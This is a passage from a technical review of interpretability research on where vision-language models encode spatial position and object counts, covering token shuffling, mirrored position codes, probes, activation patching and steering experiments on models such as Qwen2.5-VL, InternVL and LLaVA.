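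A third shuffling experiment seems to contradict these two. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly reordered LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens and tested the model on four standard benchmarks. The largest drop in accuracy was from 61.36% to 58.62%. On CV-Bench 2D, the benchmark with the most spatial content, accuracy fell only from 56.59% to 56.26%. They conclude that the language model treats the image as a "bag of tokens" and largely ignores token order.

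Most of those questions don't need the order, though. One of the four benchmarks only asks whether an object is present. CV-Bench 2D contains 788 counting questions and 650 about spatial relations, so a model could answer more than half of them without using order. When the team retrained LLaVA with the whole image averaged into a single token, accuracy fell by at most 8.5%, and they acknowledge that the benchmarks may not test spatial reasoning well. According to Cui and colleagues, a 2026 version of the work finds that the same shuffling sharply lowers accuracy on synthetic images without shortcuts. The collapse of LLaVA's boxes also shows that this model does not ignore token order altogether.

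### Do long vectors drown out position?

Qi and colleagues suggest why token order might have too little effect. They measured the lengths of LLaVA's input vectors on 5,000 captioned photographs. Visual tokens had lengths between about 10 and 1,000, and text tokens between about 0.3 and 1. In rotary attention, longer queries and keys produce larger scores. They argue that the model learns to scale down the scores of visual tokens to keep its text coherent, which also weakens the effect of those tokens' positions.

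The first step of the argument is doubtful because LLaVA's language model rescales every token's vector to a standard size before it computes queries and keys, so a long input vector doesn't directly produce a large attention score. Length could still matter because each layer adds its output to the token's running vector, and a small addition barely changes the direction of a very long vector. Position information added by the early layers might therefore take more layers to register in the visual tokens.

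Retraining gives more direct evidence. Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA twice, once with the visual vectors scaled to the length of text vectors, and once with that scaling and features from encoder layers 12, 16, 20 and 24 also added. They tested the models on 3,000 questions about coloured shapes at random positions, and on CV-Bench 2D.

| Version | Shapes | CV-Bench 2D |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.63 | 56.59 |
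| Rescaled vectors | 59.30 | 59.91 |
| Rescaled vectors and middle layers | 64.80 | 58.69 |

Rescaling helped a little on both tests, which is consistent with their account but doesn't confirm the mechanism. It lowered accuracy on one kind of relation question, about where one shape is relative to another, from 34.4% to 32.8%. The middle layers added 5.5 points on the shapes but lowered accuracy on CV-Bench 2D by 1.2 points. The gain on the shapes was largest on questions that identified objects by both colour and shape. The middle layers are among those where Chien and colleagues could still read exact positions, so the language model can evidently make some use of the encoder's layout when it arrives in a clearer form.

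### Making the two sources disagree

Shuffling the tokens destroys their order and leaves the model with whatever position information the features hold. Cui and colleagues instead made the features and the token order conflict. They left the image unchanged but mirrored the column numbers inside the vision encoder, replacing column w with W − 1 − w, where W is the number of columns and the count starts at 0. In the tabletop photograph, counting columns from 1 to 24, the encoder would treat the mug's patch as column 18 and the bowl's as column 7. The tokens would still reach the language model in their original order, with the mug's before the bowl's.

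They also did the reverse, leaving the encoder alone and mirroring the language model's position numbers. In another test, they swapped the tokens' places in the sequence but kept each token's position number. The table gives the percentage of left-or-right answers on CV-Bench that changed. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original photograph and its mirror image, except for the token-order figure for Qwen2.5-VL, which covers all 383 questions.

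| What was mirrored | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's column code | 95.4 | 93.9 | 88.5 |
| Language model's column numbers | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Order of the tokens | 2.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

When the image features put the mug on the right and the token order put it on the left, the models almost always answered according to the features. Across all the left-or-right questions, the answers with the mirrored code matched the answers to an actually mirrored photograph 84% to 93% of the time, compared with 6% to 20% for the unedited answers.

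The near-zero row for the language model's position numbers is weaker evidence for Qwen2.5-VL than it looks. Its language model assigns column numbers to the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions, so mirroring the column numbers changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians in an image 36 tokens wide. In InternVL3-2B, the same edit changed angles by 0.32 radians on average but changed almost no answers. The token-order test is better evidence for Qwen2.5-VL, and it also found no effect beyond that of an irrelevant reordering.

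With only two possible answers, damage to the encoder's code could also reverse many of them. Shifting the code sideways by half the grid changed 78% to 84% of the answers, but some of these changes may not come from damage. A shift of 12 columns moves the mug from column 7 to 19 and wraps the bowl round from 18 to 6, which reverses their order. To separate the two effects, the team located both objects in more than half of the images and rearranged the columns at random. Rearrangements that reversed the objects' order changed the answer 19 to 31 percentage points more often than those that kept it, but even those that kept it changed many answers. The mirror's effect is therefore partly real reversal and partly disruption.

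The four-option questions on What's Up help distinguish reversed positions from disrupted ones, since a disrupted model can also answer "on" or "under". Mirroring moved between 72% and 95% of the answers to the opposite side. Random rearrangements rarely did this in the Qwen models. In Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, only 3% to 12% of the answers they changed went to the opposite side, compared with 91% for mirroring. The Qwen models seem to need a coherent layout in the features before they name a side.

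Cui and colleagues also tried to remove the encoder's column information. Accuracy on left and right fell to between 48% and 50%, so the language model's own position numbering couldn't replace it. Two of the models still answered a few questions correctly for both the photograph and its mirror image (47 and 44 questions). On these, mirroring the language model's position numbers and token order together changed about 30% of the answers. The language model may therefore make a weak contribution that the encoder's signal normally hides.

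Most of the effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B came from the end of the encoder. Only four of its 32 layers let patches exchange information across the whole image, while the others work within small windows. Mirroring the position code in those four layers changed as many answers as mirroring it in all 32. Mirroring it in only the last layer changed 72.5% of answers, compared with 6.7% for the 28 windowed layers. The final encoder layer still affects left-right answers in this model, whereas Chien and colleagues found that exact positions fade at that depth in LLaVA's encoder.

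Bounding boxes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B also follow position information from the image encoder. When Cui and colleagues mirrored the encoder's column code and asked the model to locate a described object, 57.3% of its boxes matched the ones it gave when the photograph itself was mirrored. The match rate was 3.8% without the edit, and also 3.8% when they mirrored the language model's position numbers instead.

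### Images in tiles

When a model cuts an image into tiles and encodes each one separately, the features don't record which tile they came from. If a mug is in the left tile and a bowl is in the right, the language model has to use token order to tell which object is on the left.

Cui and colleagues split images into two side-by-side tiles for InternVL3-2B. Its accuracy on left-right questions fell from 73.1% to 66.7%, and swapping the tiles lowered it further, to 63.0%. The language model uses the order of the tiles, but only weakly, since a model that relied on it fully would have reversed far more of its answers after the swap.

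InternVL models normally also receive a thumbnail of the whole image. With the thumbnail included, mirroring the order across all the tiles changed only 2.8% of the answers. Boxes also depend more on the thumbnail than on the high-resolution tiles. InternVL3.5's box score fell by 36.4 points when Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed an object's tokens from the thumbnail, and by 9.7 points when they removed them from the tiles.

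### Which of three objects comes first

*Dual Mechanisms* tested for coarser position information than a row or column. It used images of three coloured squares side by side and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. It then trained linear probes on the connector's output to classify each square's token as belonging to the left, middle or right object. With only 90 training images, the probes were nearly perfect on 30 new ones.

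They also applied these probes to the background. The probes labeled the tokens above and below the left-hand square "left" too, even though those tokens show only empty canvas, so the predictions formed vertical strips. The strips appear at different depths depending on how the encoder marks position. In Gemma 3, whose encoder adds a position vector at the input, they appear before any attention. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose encoder uses a rotary code, the probe starts at chance, reaches 91.3% by layer 5 and is perfect by layer 10.

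To find out whether the language model uses the strips, the team replaced the left and right strips with those of a counterpart image, so that only the order of the colours changed. This made Qwen2-VL-7B answer with the colour on the wrong side. The answer switched whether they changed the connector's output or the visual tokens in any layer up to about 23, by which point the answer position already contains the information needed for the answer.

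A separate experiment traced what arrives there. The image has a red, a green and a blue square, and the question asks what is left of the green one, so the answer is red. A second image has other colours and a question whose answer is its third square, which is black. The researchers copied the vector at the answer position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time:

- In layers 0 to 19, the model still answered red, so nothing relevant had arrived.
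- In layers 20 to 22, it answered blue, the third square of the *first* image. The copied vector carried "third" and no colour.
- In layers 23 to 27, it answered black, so the colour itself had been copied.

The other models went through the same phases. The middle phase spanned layers 18 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and layers 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

### The language model as a backup

Next, the researchers tried to remove the order information added by the encoder. They replaced each square's vectors with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of an image, and the background vectors with those of an empty canvas. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on coloured squares and to 43% on pictures of objects, compared with 33% for guessing. Qwen2-VL-2B got only 19% on the pictures of objects, although *Dual Mechanisms* describes performance as remaining above chance.

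However, all three replacement vectors encode the position "middle", which contradicts the token order. This false signal may cause some of the drop in accuracy, so the drop probably overstates how much the model normally depends on the encoder.

After removing order from the image features, the team swapped the squares' tokens in one layer of the language model at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the swap changed the answer only between layers 11 and 20. Since the tokens carried no order when they entered the language model, it must have worked out the order from their positions in the token sequence. This agrees with Schaumlöffel and colleagues' finding that rows and columns in LLaVA were most readable around layers 12 and 13.

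Two of the five models behaved differently. In Qwen3-VL-8B, exchanging strips in the connector's output alone had no effect, but exchanging them from layer 1 onward did. This is consistent with the model's extra connectors, which deliver encoder features to those first layers. In Pixtral-12B, the exchange worked only in layers 8 to 17, where the language model builds its own order, so the encoder seems to contribute little. Pixtral also scored much lower than the others on these simple drawings, with 55% on squares, as one would expect if the language model's own ordering is a weaker backup mechanism.

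The image encoder and the language model also record different information about position. The researchers drew the three squares either further left or further right, so that the same spot held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in the other. A probe trained on both layouts told the two cases apart, so the encoder records order as well as location. A probe trained on one layout mostly failed on the other, so the encoder records absolute location too. When the researchers transplanted strips between the layouts, some answers matched the prediction from location and others the prediction from order. The language model's own signal carried almost only order.

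### Turning up the signal

If models get relations wrong because the encoder's layout signal is faint, amplifying it should help. The *Dual Mechanisms* researchers tried this on photographs from COCO, with questions such as whether a dog is left or right of a newspaper. They counted an item as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. They took the directions that their probes had learned and added them to every visual token:

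h_t ← h_t + α · p_i

h_t is the vector of visual token t, p_i is the probe's direction for side i, and α, between 1 and 15, sets the strength. The table gives the percentage of previously wrong items that became right, with the result for random directions in brackets. The last row combines their left–right and above–below results.

| How they chose α | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each item | 54.5 (13.1) | 40.2 (9.6) |
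| One value for all items | 42.6 (13.1) | 26.8 (7.7) |
| On separate items | 34.6 (17.3) | 24.2 (11.3) |

The headline figure of up to 55%, in the top row, uses whichever strength gives the right answer for each item, so it is an upper bound that a user could not obtain. When the strength was set using separate items, the probes' directions still did about twice as well as random ones. However, the test sets had only 52 and 62 failures, and for left and right in Gemma the difference was 9 corrections against 7.

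The paper reports that Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60% to 82%, assuming that amplification never made a correct answer wrong. A later check at one fixed strength found that amplification did make some correct answers wrong, although a prompt to reason step by step did this to about three times as many. The larger Qwen models made too few errors to test.

It is also unclear what the amplification strengthens. The formula, as written, adds the same vector to every token, so tokens on the left become no more different from tokens on the right. A direction learned from left and right also corrected 33% of above–below failures, almost as many as the direction learned for that axis (35%), even though the probe identified above and below correctly only 60% of the time. The researchers interpret this as a general code for "first" and "second", but it could equally mean that these directions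 change how the language model uses its visual input. The correction shows that changing the features can fix some failures, but it is weak evidence that a faint layout signal caused them.

### Where the influential tokens are

The strips would explain why an object's location isn't stored only in the tokens that show it. To study this in the encoder, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026, *Where To Look?*) corrupted an image with noise, restored one patch's vector at one layer, and measured how much of the lost match between image and text came back. Then they compared each patch's effect with how much the patch overlapped the object described in the text.

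The correlation was 0.062 across 100 examples in CLIP and ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09 in six larger models, including LLaVA and Qwen2.5. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that the influential tokens often lie outside the object, but they call their evidence for the larger models preliminary.

The paper's measure of overlap makes a low correlation likely. It divides the area shared by a patch and the object's box by their combined area. A patch 14 pixels square that lies entirely inside a box 63 pixels square scores only 196/3,969, or 0.049. The influential token that the paper gives as an example of poor alignment has exactly this score. Several other highly ranked tokens had no overlap, so influence extends beyond the object, but the correlation can't show how far.

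The object's tokens may still matter. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an object with an average vector, LLaVA-7B's box score fell from 35.3% to 5.9%. Replacing the same number of random tokens left it at 35.1%. Restoring a patch tests only whether that patch is enough on its own, so the test can miss patches the model needs. A model could need the object's tokens to identify the object and still use a whole strip of the image to determine which side the object is on.

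### Exact cells and rough order

The probes that found position missing required a more precise location than the probes that found it intact. Chien and colleagues tried to recover one cell out of hundreds, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues a precise row and column. The *Dual Mechanisms* probe had to choose among three objects at fixed places, each two tokens wide with a two-token gap between them in the Qwen models. A vector that locates a patch only to within a few columns would fail the first two tests and pass the third.

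Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that row and column information had largely faded by the end of InternVL3.5's encoder, while Cui and colleagues reversed 88.5% of InternVL3-2B's answers by mirroring its encoder's position code. Both models use the same encoder design, with 300 million parameters. The final layers of such an encoder can evidently lose the exact row and column but keep enough of the layout to tell left from right.

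Drawing a box requires coordinates, and in LLaVA and InternVL3.5 the box score depended on token order. Judging "left of" requires only the relative order of two objects, which the models in Cui and colleagues' tests took from the image features. Qwen2.5-VL's boxes also followed the image features, so this difference between tasks doesn't hold for every model. Its developers trained the encoder along with the language model, partly on locating objects, which may have preserved more precise positions than CLIP's training did.

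Researchers have probed positions most thoroughly in LLaVA-1.5. Its boxes depend on token order, and so do some of its spatial answers on synthetic images. But Cui and colleagues didn't include it in their mirroring tests, and none of the other studies mirrored the position code in its CLIP encoder to see whether "left" becomes "right". Until someone does, the finding that left and right come from the encoder covers only Qwen, InternVL and Gemma, with Pixtral as a known exception.

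## Does a spatial relation held in the language model reach its answer?

In the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models tested, information about left and right comes mainly from the image features, but the model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt. The mug's location therefore has to pass from the visual tokens to the question tokens. A model could hold the relation in its visual tokens and still answer without it.

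### The words for the objects

Kang and colleagues tested how location information reaches the answer by patching vectors from a mirrored photograph into chosen tokens. Patching only the words that name the objects, such as "mug" and "bowl", moved the answer toward the one for the mirrored photograph, but only within a narrow band of middle layers. Patching the same number of other words had much less effect. Location information therefore seems to pass through the object words before it reaches the answer.

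To isolate the part of a word's vector that encodes location, the team used the following steps:

1. Place computer-rendered objects in the cells of a 4 × 4 grid, over random backgrounds (86,400 images in all).
2. Ask the model about the objects and save the vector at each object's word in a middle layer.
3. For each object, average its vectors over the 16 cells and subtract that average, which removes what the vectors share because they all name the same thing.
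4. Average what remains over all the objects.

As a formula, with φ(o; i, j) for the vector of object o's word when the object is in cell (i, j), and φ̄(o) for its average over the grid,

Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σₙ [φ(oₙ; i, j) − φ̄(oₙ)]

Kang and colleagues call Δ(i, j) a *spatial ID*. Averaging the differences between IDs in different columns gives a left–right direction, and doing the same for rows gives an up–down direction. The 16 IDs form an approximate grid when plotted along these directions, although the two are strongly correlated in some models. The team suggests that attention from the word "mug" to the mug's patch copies the part of the patch vector that encodes position. In support, a linear formula with only three components predicted about 85% of the variation in the IDs from the model's position code.

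To test what the IDs do, they used 100 ordinary photographs, adding the ID of a chosen cell to an object's word and subtracting the ID of the mirror-image cell. Moving the object to the right in this way raised the score of "right", whichever answer was correct. Moving it away from the other object raised "far" and lowered "near". In LLaVA, sideways moves had no effect on answers about above and below.

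The team made these pushes very large, scaling each ID to five times the length of the word's own vector. They say subtracting the mirrored ID limits the total length, but IDs for opposite sides should point in roughly opposite directions, so the subtraction probably makes the push larger. Patching the object words is better evidence that the model normally uses these directions, because the patched vectors come from a real run.

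The grid has only two dimensions, and depth seems to share the vertical one. Moving an object's word upward shifted LLaVA-1.5-7B toward "above" and also toward "front". Distant objects usually appear higher in photographs, so a model that inferred depth this way would reverse front and back, as Liao and colleagues found in seven of eight models. The evidence in LLaVA is inconsistent, though, because Kang and colleagues report in their main text that the vectors for "above" and "behind" nearly coincide, but pair "above" with "front" in the figure caption.

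### Layer by layer in ten models

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* applies a similar method to ten models from five families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each question asks which quadrant of the picture contains a named object and offers four lettered options. At every layer tested, the researchers average the object word's vectors for each quadrant, using questions kept out of the test. To push an object from top left to top right, they add five times the difference between those two quadrants' averages and count how often the letter for top right becomes the highest-scoring of the four. They then subtract the count for a random push of the same length.

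The table gives the results on one of the study's two spatial datasets, in percentage points above the random push. Each of these models has 28 layers and was prompted to answer with only a letter.

| Model | Where the push went | Layer 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Object word | 8.3 | 13.7 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Answer position | 1.2 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 26.7 | 32.2 | 7.3 |
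| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Object word | 8.5 | 11.7 | 9.0 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Answer position | 2.5 | 3.7 | 8.5 | 34.7 | 24.5 | 5.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | Object word | 8.2 | 8.2 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | Answer position | −0.5 | 1.2 | 17.7 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 18.0 |

By layer 20, changing the representation at the object's word no longer affects the answer, but changing it at the answer position has a large effect, so the location information has moved there. The same direction works at both positions, although the researchers computed it only from object words.

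The paper claims that spatial information starts to affect the answer only in the middle and deep layers, well after it becomes readable. On its other dataset, the effect was near zero up to layer 8 and peaked between layers 12 and 32, later in larger models. But the table shows effects of more than 8 points at layer 4 in models with 28 layers. The study also has no probing curve of its own and relies on Kang and colleagues for the claim that locations are readable early, so it can't measure a delay between the layer where location becomes readable and the layer where it starts to affect the answer.

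The effect also depends on the strength of the push. Adding the difference between two quadrants once, instead of five times, gives the object word the average change that a real move would cause. On the study's main dataset, this changed at most 5.3 percentage points more answers than a random push in any of the ten models. Cui and colleagues reversed about nine in ten left–right answers, but they did so by mirroring the position code in the encoder, which changes every visual token at once. Models probably read location from several tokens and layers, so a normal-sized change to one word would leave most of the evidence for the old answer in place.

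A test with a uniform grey image supports this. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision, pushing the object word changed answers by 15.6 and 16.8 points with the photograph, but by no more than about 4 points in either direction with the grey image. If the later layers needed only the location in the word, the push should have worked with the grey image too.

### Raising a score without winning

A model picks the option with the highest score, so a push can raise an option's score without changing the answer. If "A" scores 10 and "B" scores 8, a push that raises "B" by 1.5 leaves "A" as the answer, even though the information reached the output.

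The push had little or no effect on most models' answers when "Let's think step by step" replaced "Answer with only the letter". With the original prompt, a push at layer 16 of InternVL3-8B raised the target letter's score by 1.85 more than a random push did, and the share of answers it changed was 23.6 points higher. With the new prompt, the score still rose by 0.42, but no answers changed. The effect on answers at the object word under the new prompt was 0.6 points or less in eight of the ten models. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 12.0 points, and InternVL2.5-8B, where the effect fell from 16.8 points to 4.2.

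*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* describes this as written reasoning closing the route from the object word to the answer. However, a model that has just read "Let's think step by step" is about to start a sentence, so the scores of the four answer letters at that moment may have little to do with its eventual choice. To check the timing, the researchers let three models write their reasoning, stopped them just before the answer letter, and pushed the object word there. At layer 16, the push changed 12.5 points more answers than a random one in LLaVA-OneVision, where it had changed almost none at the first step. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the paper calls the route open, the effect fell from 12.0 points to 1.1. In InternVL3-8B, it stayed at about zero. Whether reasoning seems to block the route therefore depends on when the researchers read the scores, at least in two of the three models.

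In a more practical test, the researchers shifted the object word's representation toward a wrong quadrant once, before the model began to write, then let it generate up to 128 tokens. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell by 18.9 points when it answered with a letter and by 15.3 points when it reasoned first. InternVL3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, which also stayed reasonably accurate while reasoning, lost 13 to 16 points. The location encoded at the object word can evidently influence an answer after written reasoning, even if it doesn't affect which letter is most likely at the start.

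In the same experiment, models scored much lower when they reasoned step by step, probably because many outputs hit the 128-token limit before giving an answer. Without any push, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 20.0%, and InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 69.2% to 4.2%. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so bad reasoning alone is unlikely to explain a score of 4.2%. In a related test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers could not extract an answer from 35% to 41% of outputs of that length.

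Two other prompts told the models to look at the image and note or describe where the object was. With these prompts, pushes at the object word changed answers in all ten models, which the paper attributes to visual grounding. But both prompts also told the models to answer with only the letter, and the step-by-step prompt didn't, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two instructions.

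The evidence for a specific blocking component is thin. In InternVL3-8B, switching off one attention head in layer 27 raised the effect of the push under step-by-step reasoning by 6.3 points. But the effect in that experiment was already 9.5 points with the head on, while in the study's main results it was exactly zero for the same condition. Pushes at layer 12 changed Janus-Pro-7B's answers more than those of any other model, yet its written answers were just as accurate under a push as without one. The paper suggests that Janus generates text by a different pathway. A simpler explanation is that the researchers tested written answers with pushes at layer 16, where the effect on the dataset in the table had already fallen to 0.2 points.

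### A proposed order of stages

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence for how LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL process spatial relations. First, the tokens that show the objects provide each object's rough position. Positions then become readable in the middle layers, and the relation appears later. A small number of attention heads carry this information, and the heads used for drawing boxes mostly differ from those used for naming relations.

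For the first stage, they used 614 What's Up photographs and replaced the visual tokens of one object with an average vector. They then asked the model for boxes around both objects and for the relation between them, chosen from four options. The target is the object whose position the question asks about, and the reference is the other object. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent.

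| Tokens replaced | Target's box | Reference's box | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Target and a one-token border | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Reference | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Reference and a one-token border | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
| Random tokens, as many as in the row above | 83.6 | 83.9 | 95.1 |

When an object's tokens were replaced, the model mostly could not draw a box around the object, but it still named the relation almost every time. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't need precise boundaries to judge a relation. This seems right, but the test doesn't show that the model can do without the object's location. The replacement tokens form a uniform blob exactly where the object was, and the surrounding tokens may also carry information about it. When only one object is replaced, the other object's tokens remain,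 and in a centred photograph of two objects, a bowl on the right suggests that the mug is on the left.

The LLaVA results add little here. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 24.8% of the relations right with nothing replaced, which is what guessing would give, and the 13-billion-parameter version got 40.2%.

The evidence that the model represents position before relation comes from two different measurements. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes for each visual token's row and column were most accurate around layer 10. Logit lens accuracy at the answer position stayed near chance in the early layers, rose sharply after layer 19 and reached about 97% at the end. But the probes show where a token sits in the grid, which the model can work out from token order without knowing where any object is. The lens may also detect the relation later than the model computes it. The timing fits the proposed order but doesn't show that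 the later stage depends on the earlier one.

*Attention knockout* tests dependence more directly. The team stopped all tokens after the image from attending to the object's visual tokens, in four layers at a time or in all layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, performance on boxes fell most when layers 16 to 23 were blocked, while performance on relations fell when any of several early and middle groups was blocked. Blocking all layers reduced both the most, and by more than blocking random tokens did. In the table, by contrast, replacing the object's tokens hardly affected the relation. This may be because the replaced positions can gather information from earlier visual tokens inside the language model, and the question's tokens can still attend to those positions. A full knockout prevents them from doing so.

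To find the heads involved, Liu and colleagues paired each photograph with a copy from which they had erased the target object and filled in the background. They ran the model on the copy, replaced one head's output at the prompt tokens with its output from the original, and measured the recovery as

MF = (L_base − L_patched) / (L_base − L_source)

where L is the penalty for the correct answer, lower when the model finds that answer more likely, on the copy, the patched copy and the original. If the penalty is 2.0 on the copy, 0.4 on the original and 1.2 after patching, the head restores half the gap. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the heads that mattered for relations clustered around layers 16 to 20, where the answer position also became sensitive in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*.

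The pairs don't isolate the relation, however, because the copy has no mug. A head could score well by encoding only that a mug is present, not which side it is on. A mirrored photograph would have kept the mug and changed only its side.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ten highest-scoring heads for boxes and the ten for relations had two in common, and the top fifty had three. Two random sets of fifty from the model's 784 heads would also share about three. The overlap in the top ten is well above chance, but beyond that the two rankings look unrelated. Switching off the heads that mattered for boxes also sharply reduced accuracy on relations, which suggests that the two tasks share more than the rankings show.

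### What the visual tokens still hold

If location passes to the question tokens in the middle layers, the visual tokens might no longer matter in later layers. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tests what the visual tokens hold through their *value vectors*, the content that attention copies from a token to later ones. LLaVA-OneVision-7B computes four value vectors per visual token in each of its 28 layers, which gives 112 sets, and the paper reports the best set for each task. It compares that set with the connector's output and with SigLIP, LLaVA-OneVision's encoder, as it was before training with the language model. Higher scores are better.

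| Task | Connector output | Best value vectors | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate an object from its background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Mark the region of a named class | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Mark the region that a phrase describes | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Match points between two images | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |

The value vectors beat the connector's output on every task but fell short of the original SigLIP on the first two and on a third task, finding similar objects across images. Picking the best of 112 gives the language model an advantage over the other columns, so the true gain is probably smaller. SigLIP beat the connector's output on every task. The team attributes this gap to the encoder's training with the language model, but the connector could also account for some of it.

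On most segmentation tasks, scores peaked around layers 14 to 18 and then dropped. Scores for matching points between images peaked around layer 10. Scores for marking the region a phrase describes, the task closest to locating an object, also declined after layer 17 but stayed above the score at the connector. So the visual tokens still held usable information about object regions in the last layers, even though Kang and colleagues found that patching them there no longer affected left–right answers.

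Some visual content in the late layers even lowers scores. Each value vector has a matching key, which determines how much attention the token receives. In the last ten layers of LLaVA-OneVision, 14 of 40 sets of keys were nearly the same for every image. Blocking text tokens from reading through such keys raised LLaVA-OneVision's score on a yes-or-no test of object positions from 145.0 to 153.3 out of 200, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 160.0 to 165.8. On a counting test, also scored out of 200, LLaVA-OneVision improved from 170.0 to 175.0, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 182.5.

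The team also compared the value vectors with the model's written answers on the same questions. When asked which of two images shared the style of a third, the model was right 53.8% of the time, close to guessing, while comparing value vectors was right 81.1% of the time. In 33.3% of cases, the vectors gave the right answer and the model gave the wrong one. The gap was much smaller for matching points between images, with 41.0% correct for the vectors and 36.0% for the model. None of these tasks involves a spatial relation, so the results show that a model can fail to use information in its visual tokens, but not that this happens with left and right.

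### From "readable" to "unused"

When a probe in a middle layer does well but the model answers poorly, the two accuracies only partly support the common inference that the late layers are at fault. If the probe is right on 85 of 100 questions and the model on 60, the probe must be right on at least 25 of the 40 that the model gets wrong. If the model is right on 80, that minimum falls to 5 of 20, so the probe may be wrong on most of the questions that the model fails. In a study called Sophon, probes at the answer position scored 80% to 86% while the answers were near chance, which leaves much less room for the probes to have failed on the same questions as the model. The inference also requires that the probe's accuracy come from the image and not the wording of the question.

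Kang and colleagues analyzed the questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B got wrong separately from those they got right. They read the two objects' horizontal positions from the vectors of the objects' words and compared their left-right order with the true one. On the questions the models got wrong, the order read from the words leaned toward the wrong one. The team concludes that the later layers reasoned correctly from wrong locations. This order differed only statistically between right and wrong answers, so some errors could still arise later, but for these models a good average probe score would have wrongly suggested that the errors arise in the later layers.

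They then tried to find where the wrong locations came from. Blurring the object, compared with blurring other parts of the photograph, had less effect when LLaVA answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. They attribute this to the vision encoder failing to detect the object, but attention inside the language model could produce the same pattern by reading from the wrong patches. They also added the correct spatial IDs to the object words. At layer 1, this raised LLaVA's accuracy by 13.4% on synthetic images like those used to build the IDs, so the later layers can use a correct location when they get one. This doesn't show that the encoder is at fault, because the added IDs also bypass the connector and the attention step that copies location into the words. Adding them in the middle or later layers had little effect. For Llama, where they suspect the copying step is at fault, the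 best gain was about 1%.

Unlike a probe, patching can show whether the rest of the model responds to a state, and at which token and layer. It also helps explain why some readable information goes unused. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe on the word "mug" might still identify the mug's side perfectly, even though the answer no longer depends on the state at that word. This would be harmless, because the information has already reached the answer position. A researcher who saw only the probe result and a wrong answer could mistake the leftover copy for information the model had failed to use.

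Most patching experiments still start from correct answers and make them wrong. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* pushed written answers only toward incorrect quadrants, which shows that spatial information can reach the answer but not why it fails to on a particular question. A more informative test would take only questions the model gets wrong, replace the state at the answer position with one from a similar photograph it gets right, and see how early in the layers the swap corrects the answer. If a normal-sized swap at the object words is enough, those words already held the wrong location. If only a swap in the last few layers works, the error occurs in turning the relation into a word.

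## Where does the count go missing?

To report three spoons in the tabletop photograph, a model has to complete four steps:

1. Mark each object. The vectors must distinguish spoon from tabletop, and one spoon from the next.
2. Add up the marks. Something in the model's state must differ between three spoons and two or four.
3. Hold the total. The result must reach the answer position and last until the final layer.
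4. Name it. The output layer must give "3" a higher score than any other number.

A wrong count can come from any of these steps, and most experiments test only one or two. A probe that reads one visual token at a time tests marking. A probe on the average of all the tokens, such as Chandhok and colleagues' encoder probes, also mostly tests marking, because taking the average sums across the tokens. The answer position is a single vector, so if a probe can read the count there, the model must have added something up itself. Testing the naming step requires comparing that total with the number the model writes.

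### Marks on a Go board

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a tiny vision-language model from scratch so they could control which counts appeared in its training data. Its vision encoder and language model each have two layers. The images show 19 × 19 Go boards with black stones to count and white stones to ignore. Each stone is as wide as one patch, so every point on the board has its own token.

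The language model first learned to count a given letter in a string, up to 99. The full vision-language model then learned to count black stones on boards with at most 49 of them, while it kept practising on letters. It was always right on boards with up to 49 stones, but its accuracy was 0% from 50 stones onward, even though it still counted up to 99 letters perfectly.

Pang and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect whether a single token shows a black stone, using only boards with up to 49. Adding up the probe's outputs gives what they call the hidden number:

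N_H = Σᵢ f(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the encoder's vector for token i, and f(zᵢ) is 1 if the probe detects a black stone there and 0 otherwise. With N_G for the true number and N_P for the model's answer, they define two errors:

vision gap = |N_H − N_G|

language gap = |N_H − N_P|

If the probe finds all 75 stones on a board but the model answers 49, the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26. In the experiment, the vision gap stayed at about zero up to 120 stones, while the language gap jumped at 50 stones.

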